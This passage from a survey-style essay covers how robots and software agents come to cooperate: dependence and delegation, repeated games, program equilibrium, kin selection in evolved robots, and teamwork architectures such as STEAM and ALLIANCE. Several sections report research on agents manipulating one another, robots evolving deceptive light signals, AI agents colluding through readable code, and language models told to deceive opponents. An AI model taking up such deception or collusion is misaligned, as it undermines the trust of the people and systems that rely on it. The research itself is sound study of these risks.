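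The same theory gives a rough measure of bargaining power. An agent counts the others that can do what it needs and that also need something from it, and it discounts each for competing requests. If all the robots are fully competent, a spotter with no other offers adds 1 to the lifter's total, and one with three rival offers adds a quarter. A lifter with one spotter of each kind therefore has a bargaining power of 1.25. If the first spotter's charger comes free, that spotter no longer needs lifting, and although the lifter's abilities have not changed, its total drops to 0.25.

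However, agents act on the dependence they believe exists, and they can miss a real dependence or see one that isn't there. The lifter may overlook a real dependence because it has an outdated report that the spotter's camera is broken. It may also wait for a spotter when the barcode reader on its own fork would have found the crate. Even when an agent correctly believes that another can help, trust also requires believing that it will. Falcone and Castelfranchi set separate thresholds for ability and willingness, and an agent looks for partners that it believes are above both.

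Suppose the lifter can choose among three spotters. The first has the best camera, but the lifter believes its lens is cracked. The second sees well but has twice driven off before finishing a job. The third sees just well enough, and it needs the panel moved off its charger. The lifter will choose the third, although the first might have served it better. The third spotter's need counts in its favour, because needing something in return is one of the main reasons to expect an agent to keep its side of a bargain.

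Because agents choose partners based on their beliefs, an agent can gain partners without gaining any ability. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe how it can deprive another agent of a skill, convince that agent it has lost one, give it a new need, or lower its opinion of competing agents. A theory of why machines would help each other therefore also explains how they might manipulate each other.

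### From relying on a robot to having its promise

An agent that depends on another must still decide to act on that dependence. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, analysed this decision, the *delegation* of part of a plan, as a set of beliefs and goals. In the weakest form of delegation, the other agent need not know about it. Suppose the spotter is taking stock and shines a lamp on each crate as it reads the label, while the lifter waits for the light to fall on crate 12. The two have exchanged no messages, but the lifter believes that the spotter can find the crate and will do so in time, prefers this to searching by itself, and therefore plans not to search. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, contrasts this with stronger forms, in which one agent assigns the task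 to the other by authority, exchange, agreement or a request for help, and the other accepts.

*Goal adoption* is the helper's side of the relation. The spotter has the goal because the lifter has it, and only for as long as the lifter does. This time limit distinguishes adoption from two robots happening to have the same goal. If the lifter's owner cancels the order for crate 12, a spotter that adopted the goal stops searching, while one with its own reasons for moving the crate continues.

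The definition doesn't specify the motive. The spotter may adopt the goal because it wants the panel lifted in return, because the lifter's success is a step towards a goal they share, because the lifter has authority over it, or because its designers made it benevolent. The motive matters when something goes wrong. If the crate slips off the fork halfway to the bay, a spotter that agreed only to find it has done its part and can demand that the lifter lift the panel, while a spotter with a stake in the delivery has a reason to look for the crate again.

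When one agent asks and the other accepts, they have what Falcone and Castelfranchi call a *contract*. Both believe, and know that they both believe, that the lifter has the goal, that the spotter can achieve it and intends to, and that the spotter has a *social commitment* to the lifter to do so. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* distinguishes a social commitment from an individual commitment, which is an agent's resolve to do something, and from the collective commitment of a group. A robot that only intended to find crate 12 could drop the plan without letting anyone down. A team's joint intention also obliges its members to tell each other when the task is done or hopeless.

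Contracts also vary in how much the helper has to understand. If the lifter asks where crate 12 is, literal help is giving the location. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call overhelp, the spotter also gives a clear route to the bay. In critical help, it changes the plan but still achieves the result, perhaps by pointing out an identical crate closer by. In hyper-critical help, it ignores the request and sends the lifter to a charger because the lifter's battery is nearly empty. The last three kinds require the spotter to work out why the lifter asked. They also cause conflicts in which the spotter is trying to help but the lifter wanted exactly what it asked for.

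The account so far defines a commitment but doesn't explain why a self-interested robot would keep one. Once the lifter has its directions, it still gains by driving off, unless breaking its commitment would leave it worse off later.

### Meeting again

When robots meet repeatedly, defecting in one round can lower a robot's score in later rounds. In the loading bay example, each robot scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and its partner scores 0. If both robots follow a rule of permanent retaliation, each cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round.

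Game theorists weigh the future with a *discount factor*, written here as *d*, which lies between 0 and 1. A point in the next round is worth *d* points now, a point in the round after that is worth *d*², and so on. One can also read *d* as the probability that there will be another round. A robot that always cooperates with a partner following the rule gets

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

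A robot that defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. A defector gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, and when *d* is 0.5 the discounted losses add up to exactly 2. When *d* is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting is worth 9. When *d* is 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so the robot does better by defecting.

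The threshold is not very demanding, since a 0.5 probability of another round means only two meetings on average. The threat is also credible. Once a partner will defect forever, a robot earns 1 point a round by defecting and nothing by cooperating, so it does better by carrying out the punishment.

The result has limits. If both robots know which round will be the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Under the rule, a single misread sensor can also end cooperation for good. Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two robots that always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. Neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

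### Reading the other program

Programs, unlike people, can show each other the code that will make their decisions. This makes cooperation possible in a single round, without the threat of punishment in later rounds. Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and both then choose a move. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player would score more by submitting a different one.

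Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, illustrate this with a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to publications from 1984, 1988 and 1998. To make the comparison, CliqueBot needs a copy of its own source code. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the rules can provide one, or the programmer can write CliqueBot as a *quine*, a program that reproduces its own source code.

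If both firms at the loading bay install CliqueBot, each scores 3. Neither gains by switching to another program, because the remaining CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, and the firm that switched can then score at most 1 (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*).

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that program equilibria can produce any combination of average scores that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the score the others cannot prevent it from getting. In the loading bay, that minimum is 1 point. Not all of these combinations are fair. If robot A always clears its crates and robot B does so half the time, A averages 1.5 and B averages 4. Both averages are above 1, so a suitable pair of programs can hold the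 robots to this arrangement. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares programs' text rather than their behaviour. If another programmer writes a slightly different version, the two versions will defect against each other, although each cooperates with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two agents that defect because one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

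One repair is to have the program look for a proof of what its opponent will do. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof, below a set length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement, and the copies find that proof and cooperate.

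*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used agents of this kind that no real computer could run. The 2016 paper replaced them with computable ones. Duclaux and colleagues have since put the theory into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also settled what happens when DupocBot plays its counterpart CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because the proof system proves only true statements. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, which gives them 5 and 0 respectively with the loading-bay scores.

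Proofs are of little use against a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything relevant about it. Another repair uses simulation. A program devised by Caspar Oesterheld cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but sooner or later one of them cooperates outright and the chain ends. If the probability of cooperating outright is 5%, a program that always defects averages 1.2 points against Oesterheld's program, while one that always cooperates gets 3. Cooper and colleagues point out that the chain of simulations works like a repeated game, with each simulation standing for an earlier round.

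With three or more players the method can fail, because each simulation can start two new ones and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers, which fixes the number of simulated rounds. With this change they recover nearly the full range of Tennenholtz's equilibria. They also prove that no simulation-based program can do this without shared randomness.

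Real machines seldom have access to each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only partial information about its opponent. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could hold in equilibrium and the amount that evolved in a population of programs. If a player can always swap in a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, this advantage disappears and only the equilibria of the ordinary game remain. A firm could make such a swap by publishing one program and running another. Because Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation as a model of collusion between AI agents, they see limiting what agents can learn about one another as a possible safeguard.

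Language models make such games practical because they can write and read the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when every identifier was scrambled. In a second experiment, models wrote programs that their opponents could read, and revised them over ten rounds. Models instructed to deceive when it was to their advantage did not score substantially more than their opponents.

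### Helping relatives

With bargaining, retaliation and code-reading, a machine helps because it gets something back. But in the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping can spread through evolution even if the helper never gains, as long as enough of the benefit goes to others that carry the same gene. Helping increases when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the recipient gains and *r* is how closely the two are related.

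Biologists can rarely measure *b* and *c* in animals. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) set both values in an experiment with simulated robots. Eight small wheeled robots had 60 seconds to push eight food items to the white wall of an arena. A robot that delivered an item either kept the reward, worth *c*, or gave it up so that the other seven could split a reward worth *b*. Each robot's 33 genes set the connections of a small neural network, which steered the wheels and decided whether to share. The genes started at random values, and robots with higher scores were more likely to pass theirs on.

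Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning. Eight clones gave an *r* of 1, eight robots drawn at random gave 0, and mixed groups gave values close to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They ran each combination of these five values and five ratios of *c* to *b* 20 times, with 200 groups evolving over 500 generations. In every case sharing became common when *r* exceeded *c/b* and stayed rare when *r* was lower. When the two were equal, the level of sharing drifted and varied widely between runs, as one would expect if selection favoured neither choice.

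This is strong evidence for the rule within the simulation, although the set-up favoured the rule. The benefit of a shared item did not depend on what the other robots did, whereas in nature help is often more valuable when others help too. The robots could not recognise relatives or remember past meetings, and did not need to, because the experimenters had already decided which robots were grouped together.

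*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes a related experiment in which helping took physical effort. Robots in groups of ten could push small tokens alone, earning a point for themselves per token, or push large tokens together, earning a point for every robot in the group. When there were only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together in all 20 runs, although a robot that stood aside would have received the same point. When there were both kinds, groups of unrelated robots specialised in the small tokens. Groups of clones mostly pushed the large ones, although this put the individual robots that did the pushing at a disadvantage.

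### Honest and deceptive lights

Relatedness can also determine whether robots signal honestly. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated 100 colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres across with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Signalling carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others might lose its place.

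Floreano and colleagues tested colonies of either clones or unrelated robots, and selected either the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations. The robots began with random behaviour, so the blue light had no meaning at first. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* explains that communication is difficult to start this way because signalling and responding are each useless without the other.

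Among clones selected by colony, robots in 12 of the 20 runs came to light up near the food, and other robots learned to approach the light. In the remaining eight runs, robots tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of those, other robots learned to stay away from the light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197, but no colony of this type switched signals in the last 200 generations. The inferior convention was stable because a robot that switched while the others did not would have misled them.

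Among unrelated robots that competed as individuals, blue light became a deceptive signal. Robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs the others were still drawn to the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early on, when robots flashed at random, blue light was a fair guide to food because robots gathered near the food. Once the others had evolved to follow the light, a robot could gain by flashing away from the food. These colonies did worse than control colonies whose lights did not work.

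Unrelated robots also evolved useful signals when whole colonies succeeded or failed together. This is close to mutual dependence, since a robot's genes could spread only if its colony did well. It suggests that designers who want honest signals can reward the group instead of making the robots identical. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* extends the idea of kinship to learned behaviour, with robots that reduce their own chances of survival to help others with which they share information.

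### Why reciprocity failed to evolve

In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) found that unrelated robots did not evolve reciprocity, even though patient strangers can profit from it. Their simulated robots foraged in pairs and occasionally got stuck. A partner could free a stuck robot five times faster by staying close to it, but lost foraging time by doing so. Clones evolved to help, while unrelated robots avoided helping and did it less often than they would have by accident if they could not see each other.

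André and Nolfi then added a memory neuron that recorded how often the partner had helped before. Reciprocity still did not evolve in any of ten runs of 2,000 generations. The robots were capable of it, because the researchers could breed reciprocators by rewarding that behaviour directly. When they added about one of these per generation to a selfish population, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. But the closest reciprocator differed from a selfish robot by at least 15 mutations. The early steps towards reciprocity produced robots that kept looking at their partner and failed to eat, or bumped into it and could not get away. These robots had nothing to gain until others reciprocated too.

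The calculation with the discount factor is still correct, but it shows only that reciprocity can last once it exists. An engineer who programs permanent retaliation makes all 15 changes at once, but machines that have to find the rule through small improvements may never reach it, even when it would benefit them.

### Two robots and one charging station

In Brussels in the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Luc Steels and the ethologist David McFarland revived Grey Walter's tortoise experiments, adding work for the robots to do. As Steels recounts in the magazine Cabinet, the robots shared an arena with a charging station and several boxes containing lamps, which drew on the same energy supply as the charger. A robot could dim a lamp by pushing against its box, which left more energy for the charger, but after a while the lamp came on again. Steels and McFarland set the rates so that a robot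 could not survive alone and needed another to push the boxes while it charged.

Two robots settled into taking turns at the charging station, with roughly equal shares of work and rest, though nobody had programmed the timing. Each robot measured how much energy was available while it was charging, then worked more on its next turn if there had been too little and less if there had been plenty. When a robot ran low, it drove to the station and pushed the other one out.

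Then one robot began to work much less. The other was soon pushing boxes for twice as long and came close to collapse, although both had the same hardware and software. According to Steels, chance made one robot slightly less effective at pushing. Its partner found less energy at the station and worked harder, so the first robot found more and worked less, which left the partner short of energy again. Small differences grew until the pair reached a new stable pattern.

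In dependence theory, this is reciprocal dependence, since each robot needed the other's labour to charge its own battery. But the robots never made a bargain and were unaware of any exchange. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* allows for dependence without the agents' awareness. The robots' rule for adjusting effort was almost the reverse of retaliation, because each worked harder when its partner slacked. Retaliation would also have been risky, since a robot that stopped pushing to punish its partner would have endangered its own energy supply.

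### How much social ability does this take?

The robots of Waibel and colleagues need little social ability beyond repeated interaction, which is all the weakest definition requires. They can tell a robot from a food item, but they do not share in response to any particular robot. Steels's robots respond to the level of energy at the station and would work just as hard if a loose cable had drained it. The foraging robots of Floreano and colleagues are slightly more social because they emit blue light that others have evolved to use as a signal. One could call this an agent language with a single word, although an ordinary blue lamp would attract the robots just as well. A robot that lures others away from food produces the same effect as a lie, but it has no goal about what they believe.

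Permanent retaliation requires a robot to identify its partner and remember one fact about it. The job traders do less than that, but the rule requires no beliefs about the partner's mind, and a robot could apply it to a lift that had once broken down. CliqueBot only compares two texts. DupocBot comes closer to social action in Castelfranchi's sense, because it acts on a conclusion about what another program will decide after that program reads DupocBot's code. But DupocBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, whatever its opponent does, so it responds to what the other program will do regardless of whether that program is deciding anything.

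Contracts and the more generous kinds of help require one machine to know something about another's goals or beliefs. A spotter that sends the lifter to a nearer crate has to know why the lifter wanted the first one. A contract, as Falcone and Castelfranchi define it, requires each party to have beliefs about the other's beliefs. These abilities may make help more useful, but the experiments suggest that helping can begin without them.

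A defender of sociability could answer with Conte's broader definition, which counts any property that lets agents act adaptively among other agents as a social capacity. By that standard even the altruistic food-pushers are social, but then the precondition excludes almost nothing.

Experimenters had arranged many of the social conditions for cooperation before the robots started. They put the clones in one group, gave each of André and Nolfi's robots a single partner for the whole trial, and made a stuck robot change colour so that its partner would notice. The rules of a program game give each player its opponent's code. The lifter in a hall full of unfamiliar spotters has none of these advantages. It has to find out which of them can see, which need something lifted, and which are likely to drive off.

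## What makes several machines a team?

Suppose the lifter has found a spotter that sees well, needs its panel moved and keeps its bargains. The two have a contract for crate 12, and each will do its share. Then the spotter learns that the crate left the building yesterday. It has no reason to keep searching, so it stops. Unless the contract covers this case, it also has no reason to tell the lifter, which keeps waiting. Much of the theory of teamwork concerns what the two robots would need beyond their contract to avoid this.

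### A convoy of two

Drivers who agree to travel somewhere as a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though signs and rules help them coordinate their movements. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, used this contrast to introduce their theory of *joint intention*. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, had already examined what happens to a convoy whose drivers have only individual intentions.

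Suppose one agent is driving ahead to show another the way home, and the follower intends to stay behind until it knows the road. Each intends to do its part for as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. If the leader then realises that it doesn't know where the follower lives, it may speed away and leave the follower puzzled, because a rational agent gives up a goal it believes impossible. Or the follower may recognise its street, consider the job done and pull over.

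The convoy can break up even if both drivers are considerate and none of this happens, because each knows it could. When the leader takes an unexpected turn, the follower may conclude that the leader is lost and make other plans. When the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. A follower who foresees this misunderstanding may not dare to stop.

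The remedy that Levesque and colleagues propose is a *joint commitment*. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal, for some reason, when three conditions hold:

- They mutually believe that they have not reached the goal yet.
- They mutually believe that they both want to reach it.
- Until they mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone, they go on mutually believing that each of them is either still pursuing the goal or trying to let the other know that it is reached or impossible.

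Two agents have a *mutual belief* when each believes something, believes that the other believes it, believes that the other believes that it believes it, and so on without end. Agents have a joint intention when they are jointly committed to carrying out an action together while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it.

Under this definition, a leader that discovers its mistake stops trying to reach the follower's home and becomes committed to telling the follower. The follower can therefore keep driving through odd turns, because it will hear if the trip has become futile. A simpler definition would require both agents to keep wanting the goal until they mutually believed it was over, but an agent that privately discovers that the goal is impossible must drop it at once, before the other knows. Ending the commitment whenever mutual belief lapses would be no better, because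 any passing doubt about a partner would then dissolve the team.

The definition is hard to satisfy. If one driver suspects the other's motives, or merely believes that the other is suspicious, the two have no joint commitment, even if one of them thinks they have. Mutual belief may also be impossible to establish. Suppose the spotter radios that crate 12 has gone, over a link that sometimes loses messages. The lifter confirms but cannot tell whether its confirmation arrived, so the spotter has to confirm the confirmation, and then cannot tell whether that message arrived. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one does not know that it arrived, so the exchange never completes the endless chain of beliefs that mutual belief requires. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually,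 though they note that agents could also give their commitment an expiry date.

### Intending that someone else succeeds

In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) wanted a theory that also covered how a team plans. In their main example, a dinner, Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Kate does not need to know how Dan makes his lasagna, but they cannot use the same pan at the same time, and they have to agree on the details of the dessert. Kate may decide to make mushroom puffs before she has a recipe.

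A *SharedPlan* for the dinner has three parts. Kate and Dan mutually believe in a possibly incomplete recipe for the whole meal. Each intends that they make the dinner together and that the other succeed in making their assigned dishes. Each dish also has its own plan, held by one cook for the lasagna and by both for the dessert.

This theory differs from others in its use of *intending that*. Dan can intend *to* make lasagna, but he can only intend *that* Kate make her appetizer. This intention gives him a reason to keep a pan free for her or to help if she falls behind. Grosz and Kraus can therefore describe a team without a joint attitude beyond those of its members.

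Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* compares how the two theories lead agents to communicate. If Dan sees that the dessert is ready, a joint commitment obliges him to tell Kate. With a SharedPlan, he has to infer that he should tell her, because he intends that they serve dinner next and they cannot do so unless she knows the dessert is ready. This reasoning takes longer, but it also leads him to tell her useful things that a joint commitment does not oblige him to, such as where he put the serving spoons.

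Grosz and Kraus say their model has the features that the philosopher Michael Bratman requires of *shared cooperative activity*. For Bratman, two robots share an intention to paint a wall if each intends that they paint it, each intends that they do so because of both robots' intentions and through plans that mesh, and all this is common knowledge. Their plans do not mesh if one plans to paint the whole wall red and the other plans to paint it blue. A robot that plans to drag the other along the wall by force does not intend the painting to come about through the other's intention.

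*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* lists further conditions from Bratman's later account. One is that each robot keeps its intention only if the other keeps its own. For the activity to be cooperative, each must also be willing to help the other with its part.

These accounts require agents to have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and critics say Bratman's demands almost as much as most adults can manage. But Pacherie points out in *Intentional joint agency* that young children seem to act jointly long before they can reason this way. Her less demanding notion of shared intention draws on Michael Bacharach's work on *team reasoning*, in which an agent that identifies with a group asks what "we" should do, finds the best combination of actions and does its part. In the loading bay, a robot that looked for the pair of moves with the highest combined score would clear its crates, because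 the best pair totals 6 points and the others total 5 or 2. It would need little insight into the other robot's mind, but it would score 0 against a robot that reasoned only for itself.

### Is there a shared mind?

Levesque and colleagues write that a convoy appears to act "as a single agent with beliefs, goals, and intentions of its own". Castelfranchi rejected the idea of a shared mind in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, and he objects to describing a group this way. He also thinks that beliefs about the others and a common plan are not enough to make a team. A lifter that merely expects the spotter to find the crate treats the spotter as part of its environment. A team member also wants the others to do their jobs, and treats its own job as something it owes them.

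Defenders can answer that the "single agent" is only a figure of speech. Levesque and colleagues define joint commitment entirely through the members' beliefs and goals, and they prove that it implies an individual commitment from each member. Grosz and Kraus include the missing wants, since Dan intends that Kate succeed, and Castelfranchi has cited their work in support of his own point. Dunin-Keplicz and Verbrugge (2004) formalise both social commitments and collective intentions in their account of the collective commitment that leads a team to act. The objection therefore weakens the early theory's list of ingredients more than its method. The remaining dispute is whether to begin the explanation with one agent's attitude to another or with what they believe together.

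### Helicopters that waited forever

Tambe adopted these theories after trying to work without them. His team had built programs that piloted simulated attack helicopters in military training exercises, with a script for each situation that required coordination. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, the scripts failed in ways nobody had foreseen. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. In another run, only the scout survived the journey, but it still scouted the position and then waited for the rest of the company.

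The programmers could write a new script after each failure, but larger exercises kept producing new failures. Tambe instead gave every pilot the same general rules of teamwork, in a system called STEAM. The rules come from joint intention theory, and they divide a mission into smaller joint tasks much as a SharedPlan does. Before a joint task, the leader broadcasts a request, and the others announce their commitment in turn. The leader repeats the request if the replies do not arrive in time, and nobody starts until everyone has committed.

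Each pilot keeps its own copy of a "team state", a record of what the team mutually believes. If a pilot concludes that a task is finished, impossible or pointless, and the team state does not include this, the pilot broadcasts it. So before anyone swerves, a pilot that sees tanks ahead reports their position and tells the company to abandon the flight plan. STEAM also lists the roles a task requires. If nobody is assigned to scout, a suitable subgroup volunteers. If the only scout has crashed, the company concludes that the mission has failed and flies home.

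Broadcasting everything would be costly, and dangerous in hostile territory. STEAM compares the cost of a message, *C*, with the expected penalty for silence, *pM*, where *p* is the probability that the teammates do not already know and *M* is the penalty for a misunderstanding. A pilot should send the message when *pM* > *C*. Suppose a message costs 1 and there is a 10% chance that the others have missed something. If the penalty for missing a tank is 50, the expected penalty for silence is 5, so the pilot reports the tank. If the penalty for missing a landmark is 2, the expected penalty is 0.2, so the pilot says nothing. STEAM itself uses estimates of low, medium and high instead of numbers.

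Tambe compared teams of four pilots under six sets of conditions. The team that used this rule completed its mission in all six. A team that always communicated also completed all six, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A team that communicated only when the penalty was high failed its basic mission, and under normal conditions it got stuck on the way to the battle position. These results support selective communication, but they do not compare STEAM with the old scripts. On that comparison, Tambe reports that STEAM handled all the failures on his list, and estimates that scripts with the same abilities could have needed hundreds of special cases. Programmers then reused all 283 of STEAM's rules for a team of transport helicopters without writing new coordination rules.

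### Announce, bid, award

STEAM's pilots commit to a task together. In the *contract net*, a protocol that the computer scientist Reid Smith devised around 1980, agents divide up tasks much as a builder hires subcontractors. In this kind of negotiation, as Parker describes it in *ALLIANCE*, an agent that knows of a task broadcasts a request for bids. Agents that are free and willing reply, the first agent awards the task to one of them, and the winner may recruit others in the same way.

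Suppose three robots must each fetch one crate, and each bids its travel time in minutes.

| | Crate 1 | Crate 2 | Crate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot A** | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| **Robot B** | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| **Robot C** | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The manager auctions the crates in order. A wins crate 1 with a bid of 2 minutes. C wins crate 2 with a bid of 6 against B's 8. Only B is left for crate 3, and it needs 10 minutes for the job, so the total is 18 minutes. The best assignment sends A to crate 2, B to crate 1 and C to crate 3, for a total of 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 minutes.

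Every robot bid honestly, and the manager always chose the lowest bid. But A's bid for crate 1 did not show that A was also by far the nearest robot to crate 2, or that B could fetch crate 1 in only one minute more. The result depends on the order of the auctions. Three of the six possible orders give the best total of 11, two give 15 and one gives 18.

A manager that collected all nine travel times before awarding anything could find the best assignment, but the team would rely more heavily on that one machine. The robots could also trade before they set off. If B and C exchange crates, both travel times fall, B's from 10 minutes to 8 and C's from 6 to 5. If A and B then exchange, B's time falls from 8 to 3 while A's rises from 2 to 3, which brings the total to 11. A self-interested A would ask B to compensate it for the extra minute, as the job traders do with their points.

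Even a perfect assignment helps little if the robot that wins a task breaks down before finishing it. Parker complains that designers of such systems usually assume that the robot will eventually finish, or that an outside monitor will report the failure. In her experience, physical robots fail very often.

### Impatience and acquiescence

Parker's own system, ALLIANCE, has no auction and no manager. Each robot broadcasts what it is doing at regular intervals, and the others may listen or not. Every robot also keeps a number for each task it can perform, its *motivation*, and starts the task when that number passes a threshold. The motivation *m* changes at each time step as follows:

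*m*(*t*) = [*m*(*t* − 1) + impatience] × *s* × *b* × *n* × *g*

Each of the last four factors is normally 1, but can become 0, which resets the motivation. The factor *s* becomes 0 when the robot's sensors show that the task does not need doing, *b* when the robot is busy with another task, *n* when it first receives a message that a particular teammate has started this one, and *g* when it decides to give up the task. Impatience is high if no robot is doing the task, and low if a teammate reports working on it and has not yet taken too long.

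Suppose the threshold is 60, and an idle robot's motivation rises by 10 a minute when no teammate is unloading a truck and by 2 a minute when one is. The robot will start unloading after 6 minutes in the first case and 30 in the second, unless the truck is empty by then. In Parker's example, robot A unloads boxes and robot B carries them to a conveyor belt. Dirt on A's camera stops it from finding boxes, but A does not detect the fault and keeps trying. B runs out of boxes to carry, and its impatience grows until it begins to unload the truck itself. A then gives up the task, which Parker calls *acquiescence*. A robot also acquiesces if it fails for long enough, even if no teammate has taken over.

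Parker tested ALLIANCE on three small wheeled robots, Green, Blue and Gold, which had to find two mock waste spills, move them and report progress periodically. When the experimenters obstructed Green's search, Blue took over, using a different search method because its side sensors had failed in earlier runs. In a typical run, Green and Blue then moved one spill each while Gold reported. When the experimenters removed Blue, Gold took over Blue's spill, and Green and Gold occasionally paused their work to report.

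Parker also proved that, under certain conditions, either the team completes its mission or some robot has failed. If a robot has failed, the only tasks left undone are those it was built to do or that depend on it. The conditions include that every task has a robot able to do it and that robots make progress when they work. ALLIANCE is weaker when tasks affect one another. Unless a designer specifies the order, two cleaning robots may wash the floor, then spill rubbish on it while emptying the bins and have to wash it again. Parker also assumes that robots report their work truthfully. A robot that falsely reported working on a task could delay its teammates, but only until their patience ran out.

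### When the team is an agent

A team may divide up work well without being an agent in its own right. *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how it wants those surroundings to be, and the capacity to act on the surroundings when the two do not match. A group, like a person, can meet these conditions.

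It also has to keep its attitudes consistent, which can be difficult. Suppose three robots should lift a shelf only if the floor is dry and the load is light, and they vote on each question.

| | Is the floor dry? | Is the load light? | Should we lift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Robot B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Robot C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

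Each robot is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for lifting and rejects the lift. One solution is to vote only on the reasons and derive the decision from them. The team then lifts the shelf, although two of its three members judge that it should not. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, so calling the group an agent is more than shorthand for describing its members. The members' votes and the rule for combining them still determine the result together, so the group agent needs no mind separate from theirs.

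A STEAM company is a fairly good candidate for group agency. Its team state represents the world, its joint intentions set its goals, and it reorganises when a task fails. An ALLIANCE team also corrects mismatches between the world and its mission, but it has no team-level record of either. It has only the numbers stored in each robot. In a contract net, the goal may belong to the manager alone.

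A group can also be an agent without its members working as a team. Hammond's *Distinguishing joint actions from collective actions* describes a corporation that acts intentionally through two employees who know nothing of each other. If that is possible, a group of machines could act as one agent even if no member had a joint intention with any other. Some philosophers doubt that joint action requires a group agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* presents an alternative in which "the robots lifted the shelf" describes a single event with several agents.

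*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) objects that List and Pettit never connect the functional side of their account with the normative side, which treats group agents as artificial persons accountable to others. This connection matters more when a group's members are machines. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List compares corporations with AI systems, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like corporations, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible agents. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if some arrangement transfers liability for what they do. In a team of robots, the question of responsibility could arise both for each robot and for the team as a whole.

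### Minds or a protocol

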